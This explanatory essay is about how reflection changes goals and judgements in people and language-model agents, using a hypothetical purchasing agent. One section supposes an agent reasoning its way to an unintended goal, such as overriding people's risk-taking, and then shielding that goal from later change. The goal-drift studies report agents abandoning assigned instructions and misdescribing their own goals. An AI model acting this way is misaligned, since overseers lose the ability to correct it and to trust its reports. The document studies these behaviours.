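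Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, so bets on them never settle. Their prices must still be consistent with those of related statements, but within those limits they could end up at many different values, depending on how the market was set up. In this respect, such statements resemble final goals, since no amount of evidence forces two agents to agree on them. However, undecidable statements usually aren't identified in advance, and the market keeps adjusting their prices as connections with other statements emerge.

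Suppose some of the statements are about how good an outcome would be, such as "keeping this supplier is worth more than 5 dollars". The market will revise these along with the others. No separate component holds the agent's values while the rest learns. Insisting that only beliefs are changing may not help, since, as we saw earlier, the same choices can fit different combinations of beliefs and values.

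Learning can also change the concepts an agent uses to express a goal. Suppose the purchaser wants to stay with "the same supplier" and then discovers that its supplier is a trading name for two factories, one of which is being sold. It can follow the name, one of the factories or the people it deals with. Its old goal didn't distinguish between these options, so its new goal will be partly a choice. Proponents of the thesis argue that people face a much larger version of this problem when they try to apply ordinary values to a world described by physics.

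One reply is that none of this rules out an intelligent agent with a fixed goal. There could still be some way to build one for any coherent goal, though it may take more careful design. This seems right, and proponents of obliqueness mainly claim that such agents would be unusual or hard to build.

Another reply is that a general method may exist for translating goals from old concepts into new ones. Proponents answer that the known methods all distort the goals somewhat, and that choosing which distortion to minimise is itself a value judgement. But the failure to find a good method so far is fairly weak evidence that none exists. Logical induction is also far too slow for realistic problems, and one algorithm without separate goals does not show that every bounded agent must lack them.

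Even people who accept the thesis disagree about how much values depend on intelligence. One proponent guessed that the two are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they are independent, while a reader suggested 60. The proponent admitted it was unclear what the angle would measure.

If the thesis is right about the purchaser, the purchaser can't rely on its present goal to keep its values from changing as it learns. It also can't assume the changes are corrections, because the standard it would use to judge them is changing too.

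### Making up one's mind

So far, we have treated a statement such as "I choose the cheapest supplier" as a report that might be right or wrong. Some philosophers think that people's statements of their goals often express decisions instead. Richard Moran observes that when we ask someone whether they intend to keep their supplier, they normally think about the supplier and decide, rather than examining their past behaviour or searching their mind for an intention. He calls an answer that expresses such a decision an avowal.

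This would explain why a person can speak with authority about their own goals without being a good observer of themselves. An auditor can predict what the purchaser will do, but cannot decide for it. Deciding is not introspection in the sense used here either, because the purchaser may have had no intention to report until it was asked.

Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who resolves to stop and then finds himself at the gaming table. He can remember his resolution, but if he treats it as a fact about himself, like his height, he can still wonder whether it will stop him. To make it effective, he has to decide again, based on his reasons for not gambling.

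In Michael Bratman's account, an intention is part of a plan, so it has to shape what the agent does after deciding. If the purchaser decides in March to change suppliers in June, it stops weighing up whether to change, turns down conflicting offers, and works out which parts to test first. It may reconsider if something important happens, but it doesn't reopen the question every day. A purchaser that announces the change but makes no arrangements for it probably has a wish rather than an intention.

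David Velleman argues that people might also follow through because they want to understand what they are doing, and doing what they expect of themselves helps them understand it. If the purchaser says it will compare quotes, it will understand its own behaviour if it compares them but not if it renews without looking. Its statement can then be a prediction that comes true because the purchaser believes it. But people can also expect to do something without intending to, as when someone starts a diet expecting to give up. The same motive can also preserve a bad habit, because renewing makes sense to a purchaser that says "I always stick with my suppliers".

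An avowal therefore becomes true when the commitment it expresses starts to determine what the agent does. After saying it will choose the cheapest supplier, the purchaser should read quotes it used to ignore, switch when a new supplier is cheaper, and apply the rule to contracts that nobody mentioned. The commitment must also cause these choices, so that the purchaser would have chosen differently without it. Avowing a goal differs from inferring one from past behaviour and adopting it, because in avowing a goal the agent can reject everything it has done so far.

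A manager could test this with two identical groups of purchasing agents. One group considers the reasons for choosing the cheapest supplier and commits to doing so, while the other only reads the reasons. Suppose that before the test, both groups accept a cheaper offer from a new supplier 60 per cent of the time. If the group that made the commitment then accepts such offers 90 per cent of the time and the other group stays at 60, making the commitment has changed the agents' behaviour. A language model can keep its commitment in a new conversation only if it has some record of that commitment.

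### Reasoning towards an unintended goal

A language model that can keep such a record might also commit itself to something its developers never wanted. One argument for expecting this starts with an ordinary skill that an agent needs on a long project, checking whether each task still serves the goal above it. For example, after collecting some quotes, the purchaser checks why it collected them and recalls that it was comparing prices because the manager had asked it to.

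Usually the purchaser will stop there and report the results, but it may go on to ask why it does what the manager asks. Nobody has written an explicit answer into the model. Training has given it tendencies to follow requests, to be helpful and to avoid harm, without specifying exactly how they fit together. A capable reasoner has some reason to clarify this, because an agent that misunderstands its goal may waste a great deal of work. Omohundro similarly expects agents that can improve themselves to clarify their goals first.

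The agent may then test its answer on situations that never came up in training, such as controlling all of the company's purchasing or having no manager. Tendencies that worked well on ordinary requests may lead to strange conclusions there. For instance, an agent might decide that avoiding harm matters more than anything else, and that it should therefore stop people from taking risks even if they object. If it saves this conclusion and reads it before its next task, one unusual line of thought could affect everything it does afterwards. It may also start protecting the conclusion from later changes, because any planner with a goal has reasons to protect that goal.

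There are several reasons to doubt this will happen. An agent trained to be considerate will probably think considerately about its own goals, and most people's values survive a good deal of reflection. Proponents of the argument reply that people share brain mechanisms for empathy and social approval, which keep influencing them whatever they conclude. A language model, they add, may have nothing equivalent. Developers can also train models on this kind of reasoning, though they cannot cover every hypothetical a model might invent. If an agent settles on a good understanding of its goals early, its wish to preserve them could make it safer.

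The argument describes one way an agent could arrive at an unintended goal, but doesn't estimate how often this would happen. Much depends on whether an agent's written conclusions about its goals control what it does. If they do, letting the agent think for longer is not an adequate safeguard, because its later considerations come from the same training as its earlier ones and may share the same bias. Sixty-four such considerations could leave the agent more certain of a mistaken goal than one would.

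## What reflection does to goals and judgements in experiments

In the calculation above, the purchaser grew more confident in a mistaken estimate because all its considerations shared one bias. Researchers have looked for similar effects by comparing people and language models that reflect to those that don't. The results depend heavily on what the participants reflect on and who decides what counts as an improvement. They also depend on whether a study measures what participants do afterwards or only what they say.

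### Explaining one's preferences

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women at an American university five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then picked a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

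Of the 21 women who had written about their studies, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had analysed their reasons. The researchers phoned the women about three and a half weeks later and asked, for example, whether they had hung the poster and how much money they would want for it. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, by about 0.7 standard deviations, which we calculated from the reported test statistic. Only 40 women answered, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4 standard deviations.

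Wilson and colleagues think people describe the features that are easiest to put into words, then adopt the attitude those features imply. The women gave about twice as many reasons to like the humorous posters as to dislike them, although almost nobody in the other group wanted one. Their ratings closely matched their written reasons (a correlation of 0.93). If this explanation is right, the reasons faded once the women had the poster at home, and their usual taste returned.

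One result fits this account less well. Women who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting seemed less satisfied than women who chose a painting without analysing their reasons, although the analysis had apparently not changed which kind of poster they chose. The groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. The drop in satisfaction occurred mainly among women who had taken few art courses.

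*Thinking too much*, an earlier study by Wilson and Schooler (1991), compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. According to JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, the experts were seven trained tasters whose rankings had appeared in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who just rated the jams and 0.11 for those who first analysed why they liked or disliked them.

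But a student who prefers a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and the poster study partly addresses it by using the women's own later satisfaction as the standard.

Wilson and Schooler also had 243 students choose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither, even though rating every attribute is more systematic than analysing reasons. Wilson took part in all of these studies, so independent replications would be stronger evidence.

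The studies also cover only one kind of introspection, in which people explain their reasons. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people can focus on a feeling without trying to explain it and leave their attitudes unchanged. They also expect analysis to do little harm when the real reasons are easy to state, such as the reasons for liking a can opener. Guided interviewing, which helped people notice swapped photographs, asks how they chose rather than why.

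Reflection does not always have a detectable effect. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* reports a study in which 92 Australians valued states of health on three occasions. After the first interview, some received a booklet that explained what their answers implied and invited them to consider whether those answers still reflected their values. The researchers found no evidence that this had an effect. However, they had no independent reason to think the first answers were wrong, so the participants may have had nothing to correct.

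### Looking for bias in oneself

To correct a bias, a person first has to suspect it. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people thought they were less prone than the average American to various biases described to them. In another experiment, people who had rated themselves better than average read about the tendency to do so. Most still said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

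Any one of these people may be right, but most people cannot be less biased than the typical person. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments in 2021 with a total of 969 people, who again rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler argued in 2007 that this "bias blind spot" comes partly from trusting introspection. People judge whether others are biased by their behaviour, but judge themselves by looking for biased thoughts. A bias often works without producing any such thoughts, so people find none and feel reassured. In one of their experiments, people who first read about the limits of introspection no longer claimed to be less biased than others. This changed what people said about themselves, but it doesn't show that they went on to make fairer judgements.

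The purchaser could make the same mistake. It might ask itself whether it favours the current supplier, find only a sincere wish to save money, and conclude that it is fair. A manager may also give the purchaser too much credit for having reflected. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that people rated deliberate reasoning above intuition even after reading that both had scored 95 per cent on a test.

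### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared two ways of asking people to be fair. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the two conflicting studies from the 1979 experiment described earlier. They told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and another to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

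Telling people to be unbiased made no detectable difference. They still preferred the study that agreed with them, and the two sides still moved further apart. Considering the opposite removed both effects. In a second experiment, people chose questions to find out whether somebody had a particular personality. Those who considered the opposite chose questions less slanted towards the answer they expected, while telling people to be unbiased had little effect here too.

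The blind spot may explain this. People who already believe they are fair don't know what to do differently when somebody tells them to be fair. The other instruction gives them a specific comparison to make.

It is less clear that the change was a correction. A person with a strong prior belief can reasonably trust a study less when its result is surprising. If considering the opposite makes both sides rate the studies equally, it may also remove some reasonable doubt. It is harder to defend the two sides moving further apart, so preventing that is better evidence of improvement.

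Later experiments support the method on other tasks, but also show a limit. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked car experts to value a used car after giving them a figure that was much too high or too low. The figure influenced the experts less if they had to say why it might be wrong. But in 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that asking for too many alternatives can have the opposite effect. People who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, apparently because ten were hard to find.

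A purchaser that renews a supplier's contract because "its deliveries are reliable" could ask itself whether it would accept the same delivery record as a reason to choose the newcomer. If the purchaser is software, the manager can check its answer by swapping the two suppliers in its records, as before.

### If-then plans

People can also change their behaviour without learning anything about why they behaved as they did. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", which he called implementation intentions. In one experiment, he and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it in within two days. Of those who decided in advance when and where they would write it, 71 per cent met the deadline, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

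Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. At that size, about 74 per cent of people with a plan do better than the average person without one. A 2024 review by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests, with average effects from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome.

Effects in everyday settings can be much smaller. In a 2011 trial, Katherine Milkman and colleagues invited employees to write down the date and time they planned to get a flu vaccination, which raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points. In 2018, Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that planning gym visits did not increase attendance. In 2009, Thomas Webb and colleagues found that if-then plans had little effect on smokers with strong habits.

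The purchaser's plan could be "if a renewal notice arrives, I will open every rival quote before I sign". This may work even if the purchaser never finds out whether loyalty or inattention caused its expensive renewals. But it has to know which situation triggers the habit, because a plan tied to the wrong cue won't help. An if-then plan also doesn't change the purchaser's goal, so if the stated goal is bad, the purchaser will pursue it more reliably.

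### Can language models correct their own answers?

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems and correct mistakes. The reviews usually lowered the models' scores. GPT-4's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two. Earlier researchers had reported improvements, but some had told the model when its answer was wrong. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5 per cent. Much of the improvement came from the help, because a model that reconsiders only its wrong answers can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

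That result is now out of date for mathematics and programming. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. These models often detect a mistake partway through a solution and try another approach. They can do this without being told about the mistake, but they learned to do it from a great deal of outside feedback during training.

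Models without this training sometimes overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. In 2025, Ken Tsui put the same mistakes either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text. On average, 14 such models left uncorrected about 64 per cent of the mistakes in their own text that they would have been expected to correct in a user's. Most of the gap disappeared when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, so the models were often able to correct their mistakes but didn't do so without a prompt.

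Goals are harder to correct in this way. A computer can check a sum, but to reward a model for correcting its goals, a developer would need a standard for what counts as a correct goal. Success at mathematics is therefore weak evidence of whether a reasoning model in 2026 can find and repair a biased goal. Experiments on values and assigned goals are more relevant.

### Reasoning about values before giving advice

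Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning brings a model's advice into line with its stated values. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. For each one, a model indicated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security, achievement and tradition. The model then gave its advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Other models identified which values the advice promoted.

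The table shows the agreement between stated values and advice in 500 of these situations. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random labels scored about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Reasoning slightly reduced the agreement in three models and slightly increased it in the fourth. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but then left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make behaviour match those principles.

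The name slightly overstates the evidence. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and two of the other models are small. The four steps came from a prompt, so the test may not show what happens when a model reasons the way it learned to in training. A model may also say that achievement matters to someone's decision and then sensibly leave it out of a short reply. The advice was also text, so the study only compared some of the models' statements with others.

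Rakshit and colleagues then tried to improve the agreement. One system found mismatches between the model's stated values and its advice, and rewrote the advice. After two rounds, GPT-4o's score for immediate advice rose from 0.45 to 0.58. Another system revised only the reasoning, which moved the score for advice given after reasoning from 0.43 to 0.44.

Part of this difference comes from the design, because the same kind of automated judge guided the rewriting and gave the final scores. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the answers without telling them which system had produced each one. Ignoring ties, people preferred the rewritten advice to the original in 65 to 68 per cent of comparisons, and the advice based on revised reasoning in 57 to 60 per cent. Checking the output seems to help more than revising the reasoning, although the two systems started from different originals.

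The auditor made the model's advice match its stated values, which is an improvement only if those values are worth following. A purchasing agent whose stated rule is "always choose the cheapest" could start buying parts that fail by following it more consistently.

### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from an assigned goal during a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed the model towards the opposite goal, such as making more profit, without ordering it to change.

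The drift score compares the model's behaviour under pressure to change with its behaviour without that pressure. If it puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable companies without pressure but only 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. When the goal was stated simply, final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal. Stating the goal more forcefully greatly reduced the drift.

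In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its environmental goal, then switch back. Most models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. The strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but in the hardest condition it often failed to sell the profitable shares it already held.

These scores show that behaviour moved away from an assigned goal, but not that an agent described itself falsely, since an agent can drift and accurately report it. Arike and colleagues therefore ended each of these runs by asking the model what goal it was generally following. GPT-4o mini drifted the most and named a changed goal in a large majority of runs. Those answers were wrong as accounts of its instructions but roughly right as accounts of its behaviour. However, the model could see its past trades, so anyone reading them could have given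 the same answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the assigned goal. Arike and colleagues present this as matching its behaviour, but its score for failing to sell the profitable shares reached 0.72 in the hardest condition, where its answer fit its instructions better than its portfolio. It may have been pursuing the assigned goal badly, or repeating the instructions when asked.

The models seem to have drifted mainly by continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, the models drifted much less. When they kept the portfolio but erased the conversation, longer profit-seeking phases no longer led to more drift. If this is right, a model's record of its past choices can cause drift, and rereading that record may not always correct it.

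### Drift picked up from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Emails and news articles alone had almost no effect on these models. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps before having each model take over from it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal.

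Versions that reasoned before acting resisted better in this test, but often only partly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but still had trouble following it. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini after a long switching task, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps.

Many of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. Suppose a fund has put 10 million dollars into the wrong companies in each of 32 quarters, and a new manager then puts 10 million into the right ones in each of the next 10. If prices don't change, 320 of the 420 million dollars are still in the wrong companies, and the drift score is 0.76. A purchaser could similarly award new contracts to the cheapest supplier but let the old ones renew.

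Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When they left that instruction out, GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully, so some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. The models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order. Recognising the right goal and reasoning about it helped, but neither guaranteed that a model acted on it.

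### When instructions oppose a model's values

An agent may also depart from its instructions because it has learned to value something else. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row. The agents' instructions favoured one value over another, such as speed over security or the reverse. In some runs, the code included comments in favour of the opposing value.

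GPT-5 mini kept to instructions that favoured security but gradually abandoned those that favoured speed, and by the ninth task it was breaking the speed instruction in every run. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned an instruction to keep users' data unaltered when the comments appealed to privacy, and almost never did the reverse. Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy more readily. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

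Saebo and colleagues conclude that the agents hold some values more strongly than others. But some of the comments claimed to come from a security reviewer or announced mandatory privacy rules, so agents may have obeyed them because they thought their employer had changed the instructions. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same arguments to both sides of each conflict without any claim of authority.

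The study counts every departure from the instructions as drift, but a programmer who refuses to write passwords into the code may be correcting a bad instruction. The study did not require the agents to state their goals. A separate model looked for violations that they had openly planned, and confirmed the rise in GPT-5 mini's violations in favour of security. In those cases, the agent's stated plans and its behaviour had changed together.

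### Reviewing reasons or seeing a record

These experiments give some support to the idea that structured procedures and outside feedback work better than unaided introspection. Considering the opposite reduced bias when trying to be unbiased did not, and models corrected their answers better when told which ones were wrong. But structure alone was not enough. Students who rated every attribute of every course ended up agreeing less with the experts, and reasoning in four set steps didn't bring most models' advice into line with their values. The more successful methods made people or models respond to something beyond their own first account, such as an opposite result, a cue in the situation or a separate check on the output.

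This favours showing the purchaser its past choices over asking it to review its reasons. If it lists reasons for renewing, it will probably give ones that are easy to state, and may come to believe them. A table showing that it renewed in 80 of the 200 cases where the newcomer was cheaper is harder to reconcile with "I choose the cheapest supplier". The table gives any reader the relevant facts, which matters because models interpreted their own records no better than other models did.

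If the record is a long list of past renewals, a language model might treat them as examples to copy, as the fund managers seem to have done with their earlier trades. This is less likely if the record is a short summary, given in a new conversation, with the cost of the expensive renewals worked out.

A manager could compare the methods using identical copies of the purchaser. Suppose one group of copies does nothing, another reviews its reasons, another sees the summary and the last makes an if-then plan. Each copy predicts how often it will renew when a newcomer is cheaper, and then makes its choices. The results might look like this:

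| Group | Predicted expensive renewals | Actual expensive renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20% | 40% |
| Reviews its reasons | 10% | 40% |
| Sees a summary of its record | 35% | 35% |
| Makes an if-then plan | 20% | 15% |

With these invented figures, reviewing its reasons only makes the purchaser's account of itself more flattering. Seeing the summary makes that account accurate but may hardly affect the purchaser's choices. The if-then plan changes those choices the most. A manager would need to check the predictions to see the improvement in self-knowledge and the orders to see the benefit of the plan.

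The manager could usually tell 15 per cent from 40 with fewer than 50 independent renewals per group, but would need almost 1,500 per group to tell 35 per cent from 40 equally reliably.
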